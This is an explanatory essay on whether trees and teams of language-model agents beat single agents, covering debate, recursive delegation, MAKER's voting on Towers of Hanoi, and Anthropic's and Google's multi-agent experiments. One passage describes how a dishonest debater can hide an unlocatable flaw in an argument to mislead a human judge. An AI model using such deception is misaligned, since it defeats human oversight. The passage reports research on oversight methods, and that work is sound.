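Judges made other errors when combining the pieces. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Judges missed that these didn't support the claim, because the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Ought concluded that many steps were still too complex and expected larger trees with simpler steps to do better, though the experiment could not show whether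 two levels worked better than one. Splitting the work into simpler steps also creates more steps where an error can occur.

### Errors on the way up

If all 781 reasoners have to be right and each is right 99% of the time, the tree has a 0.04% chance of success under the chain formula. If each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 46%.

One remedy is to have three copies answer every question and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, this reduces a 1% error rate to 0.03%, and the tree succeeds 79% of the time. But copies of one reasoner are especially prone to correlated errors. Another remedy is to let reasoners reject bad answers. In the shortest-route task, the program checked whether the proposed first stop was next to the starting point, and answered with a question mark if it wasn't. Such checks take little work when an answer is much easier to verify than to find.

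A long argument can be wrong even though nobody can say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found this problem while testing debate, a related method in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person judges between them. People played the AI systems in these tests. For example, a 617-digit number can be easy to prove composite but very hard to factor. A dishonest debater can pick some number $X$ and claim that the 617-digit number has no prime factors below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but might have to find a factor to say which.

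Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, but as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a similar argument for every physics question they had been studying. The copies in a tree cooperate, so none of them plants a flaw, but an accidental one can be just as hard to find. If one of 781 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it only 2.6% of the time. Checking all 781 would be feasible, but a tree with ten levels of delegation would need 12 million reasoners.

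They called the problem a possible limit on both debate and iterated amplification. They concluded that people could still trust arguments short enough to check in full, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn them. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presented a new debate protocol as a way around the problem.

### Recursive delegation in practice

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a working version of the tree for reading very long texts. The software stores the text as a variable in a programming session and gives the controller only basic facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The controller writes code that looks at parts of the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on them. The code stores the results in other variables, and the controller receives only a short extract of whatever the code prints.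 Once the controller has put an answer in a variable called "Final", the software returns that answer.

Because the calls are part of a program, a few lines of code can start thousands of them. An ordinary controller has to write out each instruction, which limits how much it can delegate. The designer sets a maximum depth for nested calls. At depth 0, the controller has the programming session but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models. At greater depths, the models it calls can have their own sessions and call other models.

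Zhang and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5 as controller and the smaller GPT-5-mini as subordinate, and separately with the open model Qwen3-Coder. The tasks were answering questions about computer code (CodeQA), finding facts in 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), classifying and counting entries in a long list (OOLONG), and finding pairs of entries that meet a given condition (OOLONG-Pairs). All scores are out of 100.

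| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
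| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement comes without any delegation. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus run to at least six million tokens, far more than GPT-5's context window can hold, and keeping them outside it raised the model's score from 0 to 88. Delegation mattered most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the text fits easily into the window but the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5's score on this test rose with each added level of delegation, and the average cost per question was $0.39 at depth 3, compared with $0.16 for the model alone. Higher spending alone does not explain the gain, since another agent that could call subordinates, but had the whole text in its own context, cost $1.11 and scored only 28.4. OOLONG-Pairs has just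 20 questions, however, so the differences between neighbouring depths may be partly due to chance.

Deeper trees often performed worse with Qwen3-Coder. The model frequently made syntax errors, so having the subordinates write code too led to more failed outputs. The same design can therefore help a reliable model and harm a less reliable one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of delegation helped on complex tasks but hurt on simple searches, and a second level led to redundant calls and much higher costs.

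In another test, the benefit of delegation depended heavily on how the problem was split. LongCoT-mini is a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with one level of delegation. Delegation raised its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. In these runs, the controller had to work out how to split each problem itself. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to do this, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

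In theory, deeper trees should be able to solve much harder problems. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) considers models whose context grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. Without delegation or summaries, such a model can solve only problems that take polynomial time. With unlimited depth, it can solve any problem that takes exponential time, though the work may take exponentially long. A fixed number of levels gives no advantage over a single model that keeps summarising its own notes. These results assume an ideal model that makes no mistakes. In practice, a system with one level of delegation scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, while an agent that relied on a smaller model's summaries scored 0.1.

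The tree in a Recursive Language Model normally exists only while it answers one question, so these scores are evidence about combining members but not about compounding. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of delegation, which improved its scores by a median of 28%, but the controller in those records was the much larger Qwen3-Coder. To test compounding, they would have to train a model on its own tree's answers, build a new tree from the improved model, and repeat this for several rounds to see whether the gains continued.

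## A million-step task split among single-step agents

A tree of 781 reasoners will almost certainly fail if each has a 1% error rate and all of them have to be right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with more than a thousand times as many steps. The paper's system, MAKER, used a small language model to make 1,048,575 consecutive moves in a puzzle without a mistake.

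### Why one long run fails

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go onto the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $D$ disks need $2^D - 1$ moves. That is 63 moves for six disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

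The rule for choosing the next move is simple, so the difficulty is following it for many moves. Meyerson and colleagues report that leading reasoning models did well up to five or six disks when they had to write out every move. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, reports that the models failed completely beyond about eight.

Small random errors can explain this collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version with shuffled disk labels, so that models could not recite a memorised solution, and found that accuracy fell as expected if such errors build up. Earlier mistakes also make later ones more likely, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that this happens in larger models too. In longer tasks such as software engineering, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found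 that one wrong step made an error in the next step 11 to 14 times more likely.

### One move per agent

MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent, which is a single call to a language model without tools. The agent's prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The agent writes down its move and the resulting position, and the controller, a short ordinary program, copies that position into the next prompt. No agent sees any earlier reasoning.

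Several agents attempt each move, and the software counts identical replies until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Before counting, it discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, a step that Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model made an early mistake, argued in circles ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") and ran out of tokens before finishing its answer.

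### The voting rule

Suppose each agent is right with chance $p$, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it contains $w+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Now flip every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead and has probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $w$ is. Every way of winning pairs with a way of losing like this, so the right answer wins with chance

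$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A run of $s$ steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote, so its chance of success is this expression raised to the power $s$. With $p = 0.99$, a million-step run has practically no chance of success at $k = 2$, a 34% chance at $k = 3$ and a 99% chance at $k = 4$. Without voting, the run would go wrong after about 100 steps on average.

Requiring the winning move to lead by one more vote makes a step about 99 times less likely to go wrong, so a task can be about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, $s$, and the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$, only slightly faster than the number of steps. Votes on the same move can run in parallel, but the moves have to run in order, so the time still grows with the number of steps.

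Voting works much less well when each agent handles many steps, because two long replies rarely agree at every step. By the paper's cost formula with $p = 0.99$, giving each agent 100 steps would roughly double the cost of a million-step run, and giving each agent 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, the team measured how often different models got a single move wrong. From these rates, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects the lead and the money each would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The results for seven of the models were:

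| Model | Error rate per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none is enough | none |

A perfect run could cost less with a less accurate model. The small open model gpt-oss-20B made about 20 times as many errors as o3-mini, a reasoning model, but its tokens were so cheap that correcting those errors by voting would still cost less than a fifth as much as using o3-mini. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini instead because its hosting service was more dependable.

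The run finished without an error, and the vast majority of moves needed only three votes. With the measured error rate, the formula gives a 99% chance of an error-free run. One such run can't confirm that figure, since a system with a 50% chance could easily have produced it too.

### When agents share a mistake

The formula stops being accurate if some moves are hard for every agent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a "shared failure" state, in which every agent's error rate changes at once. Suppose agents give the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one of the million moves. The average error rate hardly changes, but the right answer wins that vote only 23% of the time at $k = 3$ and 2% at $k = 10$. The run then probably fails, and extra votes make failure more likely. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves that majority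 voting between two answers can reach any reliability short of certainty if $p$ is above one half, but tends towards certain failure if $p$ is below one half.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. No move was wrong both times, but a 1% sample would probably miss a handful of bad moves among a million. In the full run, when long and badly formatted replies were counted, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Red-flagging these replies removed some of the excess but had little effect on the average error rate, so its main value was in reducing correlated errors.

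Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The vote was still undecided after 17, so at least eight of those must have been wrong, which would be practically impossible at the average error rate. In the wrong replies the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. These replies put disk 13 in different places in the new list, so their votes were split between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the team drew extra votes afterwards.

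The same voting rule did much worse on another puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces swap places in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. They also put the strategy in the prompt and gave each agent one move. These are the success rates with GPT-5.2, where the last column is for their own method:

| Pieces per side | Moves | No voting | Voting, lead of 3 | LEAD |
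|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

In the table, voting solved the 224-move puzzle every time, the 255-move puzzle never, and the 288-move puzzle almost always, so length was not the main problem. Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few hard moves, some of which the model got wrong more than half the time. The models tended to lose count in long rows of identical pieces and wrote one too few or one too many. Hanoi disks have individual numbers, which makes this mistake much less likely.

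In LEAD, if the first votes on a move disagree, agents predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The software then counts what these predictions imply for the disputed move. A model that gets a move wrong when it starts there can sometimes get it right when it starts earlier. For up to 16 pieces per side, LEAD used about five times as many tokens as plain voting. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make per call than when it had to stop after one, so splitting a task into the smallest possible steps is not always best.

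However, Pushkin and Abbé left out red-flagging, which they doubted could catch such consistent mistakes. But MAKER's format check also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar count of the checkers would have caught boards with a missing or extra piece, so the experiment is stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER as a whole. Someone would still have to know in advance to count the pieces.

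Using several different models might also help, since each model in these tests had largely different hard moves. How much it helps depends on the task. If the errors of $N$ voters have an average correlation of $\rho$, a variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that they are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models on rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

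### Beyond a known recipe

People did all the planning for MAKER. They divided the puzzle into moves, supplied the strategy, and knew that an agent needed only the previous move and the current position. The experiment therefore assumed the first three of the four premises behind Christiano's tree of reasoners and tested only whether errors accumulate. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. Cognizant describes planning and idea generation as the next step.

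The paper also describes the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution to a problem that no single agent can solve. That is true only if the single agent has to write out every move itself. The paper acknowledges that an agent that can run code could solve the puzzle with a few lines, and defends the puzzle only as a test of carrying out a long series of steps.

In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, agents did some of the planning. Some agents split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the pieces and combined the results. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, more voting raised the success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split up multiplication, so this is weak evidence that agents could find a good decomposition for an unfamiliar problem.

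Another difficulty is that MAKER counts only identical answers as agreeing. This works for a move in a puzzle, but two good research reports will never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether two answers are equivalent, though its mistakes would then affect every vote.

A checker can work even when right answers are too rare for voting to succeed. Aksu shows that if a checker accepts right answers $\Lambda$ times as often as wrong ones, passing the check multiplies an answer's odds of being right by $\Lambda$. For the checker in the earlier example, which accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, $\Lambda$ is 20. If 10% of answers are right to begin with, 69% of those that pass one check are right, and 98% of those that also pass a second, independent check are right. With the same 10%, a vote that requires a lead of three would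 pick the right answer only 0.14% of the time if all the wrong answers agreed.

Near-perfect accuracy on each step also matters less when agents can recover from mistakes. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the game's final dragon and let them plan the steps. The agents died 605 times and still won after 27 hours. The Hanoi test, by contrast, counted one wrong move as failure. Where recovery is possible, letting agents fail and try again may be more efficient than voting on every step.

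MAKER's reliability rose steeply with redundancy, but voting did not widen the range of problems its agents could solve. Voting allowed a model that was nearly always right on a single move to make a million correct moves, but Llama-3.2-3B, which got every move wrong, would have failed with any number of votes. Capability did not compound either, because each agent started with the same abilities and instructions as the first.

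## Anthropic's research system, in which one agent directs several searchers

People planned every step of MAKER's run in advance. Nobody can do that for an open research question, because the next search depends on what the last one found. In the research product Anthropic described in June 2025, the controller makes the plan itself and changes it as results come in.

### Deciding how many searchers to start

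The controller first estimates how difficult the question is and chooses which tools to use and how many subordinates to start. Early versions sometimes started 50 subordinates for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules of thumb to the controller's instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact takes one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, while a comparison might need two to four subordinates making 10 to 15 calls each. Only complex research justifies more than ten subordinates.

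The controller starts three to five subordinates at a time, and each makes three or more tool calls at once. The first versions ran their searches one after another, and running them in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

The searchers needed better instructions too. They tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so Anthropic told them to start with short, broad ones and narrow down. Some kept searching for sources that did not exist, and some distracted each other with constant updates. Human testers also noticed that the searchers chose content farms (sites that publish articles designed to rank well in search engines) over academic papers that ranked lower. Anthropic gave them advice on judging sources, which helped.

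A controller that reads only short reports would struggle to notice when a searcher has relied on a bad page, since a summary of a bad page can look much like a summary of a good one. The citation agent looks for passages that support the claims once the text is finished, but it can't add facts that the searchers never found.

Anthropic made most of these repairs by rewriting instructions, and its models could do some of the rewriting themselves. One agent tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Anthropic reported only one round of this improvement, so the result is not evidence that such gains compound.

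### What "90.2% better" means

A team with Claude Opus 4 as controller and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subordinates outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is a relative improvement, and Anthropic didn't publish either system's score, so it could be a rise from about 20 to 38 out of 100 or from about 40 to 76. If the maximum score is 100, the single agent scored at most 52.6, since a 90.2% improvement on anything higher would exceed the maximum.

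Anthropic also did not report the number of questions, how much the results varied between runs, or how many tokens the single agent and the team of agents each used. The choice of questions matters a lot, because the team did best on questions with many independent parts. For example, when asked for the board members of technology companies, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. An evaluation full of such questions would show a larger gain than one full of questions that require long chains of reasoning.

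The team also used more computation. On average, Anthropic found, a single agent uses four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses fifteen times as many, which implies that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The company also analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, meaning that predictions based on token use have squared errors 80% smaller, on average, than predicting the mean score every time. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

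Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. But the 80% figure depends on which runs the company compared, since token use will seem more important if some runs had far larger token budgets than others. The figure also doesn't measure whether a team gets more or less out of each token than a single agent does. Upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance, by more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

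### Giving one agent the same reasoning budget

If the team's advantage comes from its extra tokens, a single agent with the same budget should do about as well. Tran and Kiela, at Stanford University, tested this on questions that chain several facts together, such as one asking for the population of the town where a certain stadium's architect was born. They set the same limit on reasoning tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer, for a single agent as for all of a team's members combined.

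They tried five kinds of team. In the first, agents worked through a planned series of steps, and in the second they solved separate subtasks in parallel. The third gave agents different roles, such as fact extractor and sceptic. In the fourth, two agents answered and then criticised each other's answers. In the fifth, several agents answered independently and a judge then picked the best answer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions.

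| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Different roles | Debate | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
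| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average score. The budget was only an upper limit, and the single agent also used fewer tokens than the teams. But its lead over the best team fell from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.3 points at 10,000. So the experiment is stronger evidence that teams waste tokens when the budget is small than that they do worse when it is large.

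The budgets were not perfectly equal either. In a single call, the Gemini models showed far less reasoning than the budget allowed, while teams made several calls and showed more. The teams may therefore have received more computation despite the same nominal budget, which would make the single agent's results more impressive.

In theory, a single agent that uses its context perfectly can do at least as well as any team, because a handoff can lose information but never create it. If the agent uses its context badly, a team might do better, because its messages might preserve something the agent overlooks. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text they gave to a small open model, Qwen3-30B. The team that worked in sequence clearly beat the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, and it also won when they blanked out 70%. The single agent was still ahead at 30%.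 It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, which is probably the closest of these tests to what a web search returns.

The teams lost information, though handoffs were not the only cause. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent also dropped the right answer this way in 9 of the 72. Because the team found some answers that the single agent missed, choosing the better answer each time would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%.

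### When one context window is not enough

Tran and Kiela's agents, unlike those in Kim and colleagues' comparisons, had no tools, so they could not look anything up. In Anthropic's system, the subordinates can look up more material than would fit in one context window. Anthropic's answer to the objection about computation is that a team can keep using more computation past the point where a single agent can't.

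This was a strong reply in 2025, when the window was 200,000 tokens. It is weaker now because, according to Willison, Anthropic's 2026 model Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, an article by a company that sells add-ons for Anthropic's programming tool, puts the reading for one BrowseComp problem at about 31 million tokens. Most of that was probably the same text read many times, so the total is not good evidence that the problem was too big for one window.

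The price suggests this, since Claude Fast gives the cost per problem as $40.56, while reading 31 million input tokens at Fable 5's rate of $10 per million would cost $310. An agent's software resends the model its whole history at every step, and Anthropic charges only a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently stored (cached). If both figures describe the same runs at list prices, at most about a million of the 31 million tokens were new text, roughly enough to fill one context window.

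A single agent can also keep material outside its window and search it with code, as GPT-5 did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Single agents now come much closer to teams on BrowseComp. A table in R&D World (2026) lists scores from Anthropic's safety and capability report. Claude Mythos 5 found 88.0% of the answers as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, while Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. These are relative gains of 6% and 5%, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement. Working as a team cut Mythos 5's failures by 44% and Opus 4.8's by 27%. The table does not give token budgets, so some or all of this gain may come from extra computation.

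### A strong controller with cheaper searchers

By July 2026, Anthropic was recommending teams as a way to save money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, the company's developer team reported that a group of cheaper Sonnet 5 workers directed by Fable 5 achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Claude Fast reports that the group solved 86.8% of problems at $18.53 each, compared with 90.8% at $40.56 for Fable 5.

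For most purposes this is a good bargain. The all-Fable arrangement solves four more problems in every hundred but costs about $2,200 more, or roughly $550 for each extra problem solved. For someone who needs the answers to be right, though, the loss is larger than "96% of the performance" suggests, because failures rose from 9.2% to 13.2%.

The result tells us little about whether a team can do more than its members, since the mixed team scored below the Fable 5 baseline. Neither The Decoder nor Claude Fast specifies whether that baseline was a single agent or a team made up entirely of Fable 5 agents. If it was a team, the comparison measures only the effect of using cheaper workers. To find out whether the abilities of controller and workers multiply, Anthropic would also have to test Sonnet 5 as the controller, once with Sonnet workers and once with Fable workers. (Cursor, a company that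 makes programming tools, has tried other mixes of models for writing software.)

Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic, tested the same mix of models on an easier subset of BrowseComp, where each problem needed only about 370,000 tokens of reading. Claude Fast reports that the mixed team cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and did no better.

The cost of handoffs explains at least part of this. Suppose the controller writes a 2,000-token instruction and gets back a 2,000-token report. Writing and reading both messages costs $0.144, by Claude Fast's calculation. Sonnet 5 reads new text for $8 per million tokens less than Fable 5, so a worker has to read only 18,000 new tokens to recover that cost. For cached text, though, the difference is only $0.80 per million. If most of the 370,000 tokens were cached, the whole saving would be about $0.30, roughly the cost of two handoffs.

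Prices have changed since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newer model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, while Anthropic (2026) has kept Sonnet 5 at $2. If Sonnet 5's cached tokens still cost a tenth of its normal price, they cost the same as Fable 5.2's. The 46% figure is therefore probably out of date, and the saving today may well be smaller.

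Anthropic also published a version of the experiment that developers can run, *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026). The task was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, and to check these twenty facts on official pages. The Fable 5 controller had no search tools, so Sonnet 5 workers did all the reading. The team was roughly 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster than a single Fable 5 agent that read about the same amount.

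That comparison depends on how carefully the single agent has to work. Abrams told it to confirm every fact with at least two separate page visits and then audit its own answer. Without those instructions, it read one source per fact and cost less than the team. The single agent's written instructions were stricter than the workers', which asked them to cross-check facts but set no minimum number of sources. Abrams also found that dividing the job into more, narrower pieces made the team more expensive, because each new worker adds a fixed setup cost.

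The team and the single agent made the same mistake in that experiment. They checked all twenty facts, but each had drawn up the list of parks from memory and put Kings Canyon in tenth place instead of Great Smoky Mountains. No worker could correct this, because the controller had asked only about the parks on its list. Abrams suggests having another worker check the premise of a question when it matters.

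A plan made at the start can also contain errors that can be found only by doing the work. In another of Martin's experiments, which Claude Fast describes, Fable 5 advised Sonnet 5 on a machine-learning task, and the pair achieved about 90% of Fable 5's own improvement for 34% of the token cost. The ideas Fable 5 initially ranked higher tended to do worse. Its advice became useful later, when Sonnet 5 was making ever smaller improvements to one approach and Fable 5 redirected it to others.

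## Controlled comparisons of one agent with a team

Anthropic's comparisons often changed several things at once, such as the number of agents, the amount of computation and the mix of models. Kim and colleagues, at Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, tried to change only how the agents were arranged. They ran a single agent and four kinds of team on the same tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A later revision added two benchmarks and brought the total to 260.

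### The same tasks in five arrangements

The single agent could take up to ten turns on a task, each a round of reasoning and action. Each team had three working agents, which worked independently, as peers, under one controller, or in a mixture of the last two arrangements. Peers debated for three rounds, and a controller could direct its subordinates for up to five rounds. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models. The last two columns show changes relative to the single agent's score.

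| Benchmark | Single agent | One controller | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9 | 63.1 | One controller, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts in documents) | 31.8 | 31.9 | Peers, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (email, calendars and other office work) | 62.9 | 62.1 | Peers, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
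| Terminal-Bench (jobs at a computer's command line) | 34.4 | 27.8 | Independent, +1.7% | One controller, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 52.2 | 50.6 | Mixture, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | Mixture, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all six benchmarks the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

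The financial questions divide into independent parts. One subordinate could search news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could look at how a merger affects operations. The controller then combined their results. A single agent went through the same kinds of sources one after another and did not cover enough of them.

PlanCraft tasks are mostly short chains in which each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A controller split the same task into three jobs. One subordinate researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs added messages but no new information.

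The budgets were less equal than the design suggests. Kim and colleagues report matching the arrangements at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the team with a controller averaged 27.7. The two had nearly the same success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. Some of the 80.8% gain on financial questions may therefore come from extra computation. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because a team that does worse despite taking more turns is badly organised for the task.

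Doubling the number of agents roughly triples the total number of turns, according to the study's fitted curve. Kim and colleagues concluded that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, however, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The curve also combines arrangements that communicate in very different ways, so it is a poor guide to large teams whose members rarely exchange messages.

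### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. Relative to 1.0 for a single agent, they report 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the mixture and 4.4 for a team with a controller.

These figures can't mean that independent agents got 17.2 times as many tasks wrong. The single agent already failed 53% of them, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. The study has a separate measure for failed tasks:

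$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of tasks completed. Independent agents completed 37.0% on average and the single agent 46.6%, so the ratio is $0.630/0.534$, or about 1.2. The ratio is almost exactly 1 for a team with a controller, which completed 46.3%.

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 from the tokens in the traces, the records of everything the agents wrote and did. It is an estimate of how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused, so it is closer to a measure of wasted effort than of wrong answers.

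Controllers did catch some mistakes. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and a controller reduced this to 8.3%. It also reduced contradictions from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Independent agents did little or no better than single agents on either measure. But teams with a controller still completed no more tasks overall than a single agent, so new failures must have offset the benefit of removing these errors. In the mixture, agents misread messages or got in each other's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a controller alone.

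Error amplification by itself was also a poor predictor of success once the analysis controlled for other differences between arrangements. More amplification clearly went with lower scores only where the single agent was strong. Each arrangement has one amplification figure for all six benchmarks, so it is hard to separate the effect of spreading errors from the effects of the arrangement's other distinctive features.

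### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The best-known result of the study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. Nobody observed a sudden change at that point. It comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all the configurations, with 20 coefficients. Two of them determine the effect of adding agents, which is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z$$

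where $z$ is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The expression falls to zero at $z = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, which the study converts to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents should raise the team's score, and above it they should lower it.

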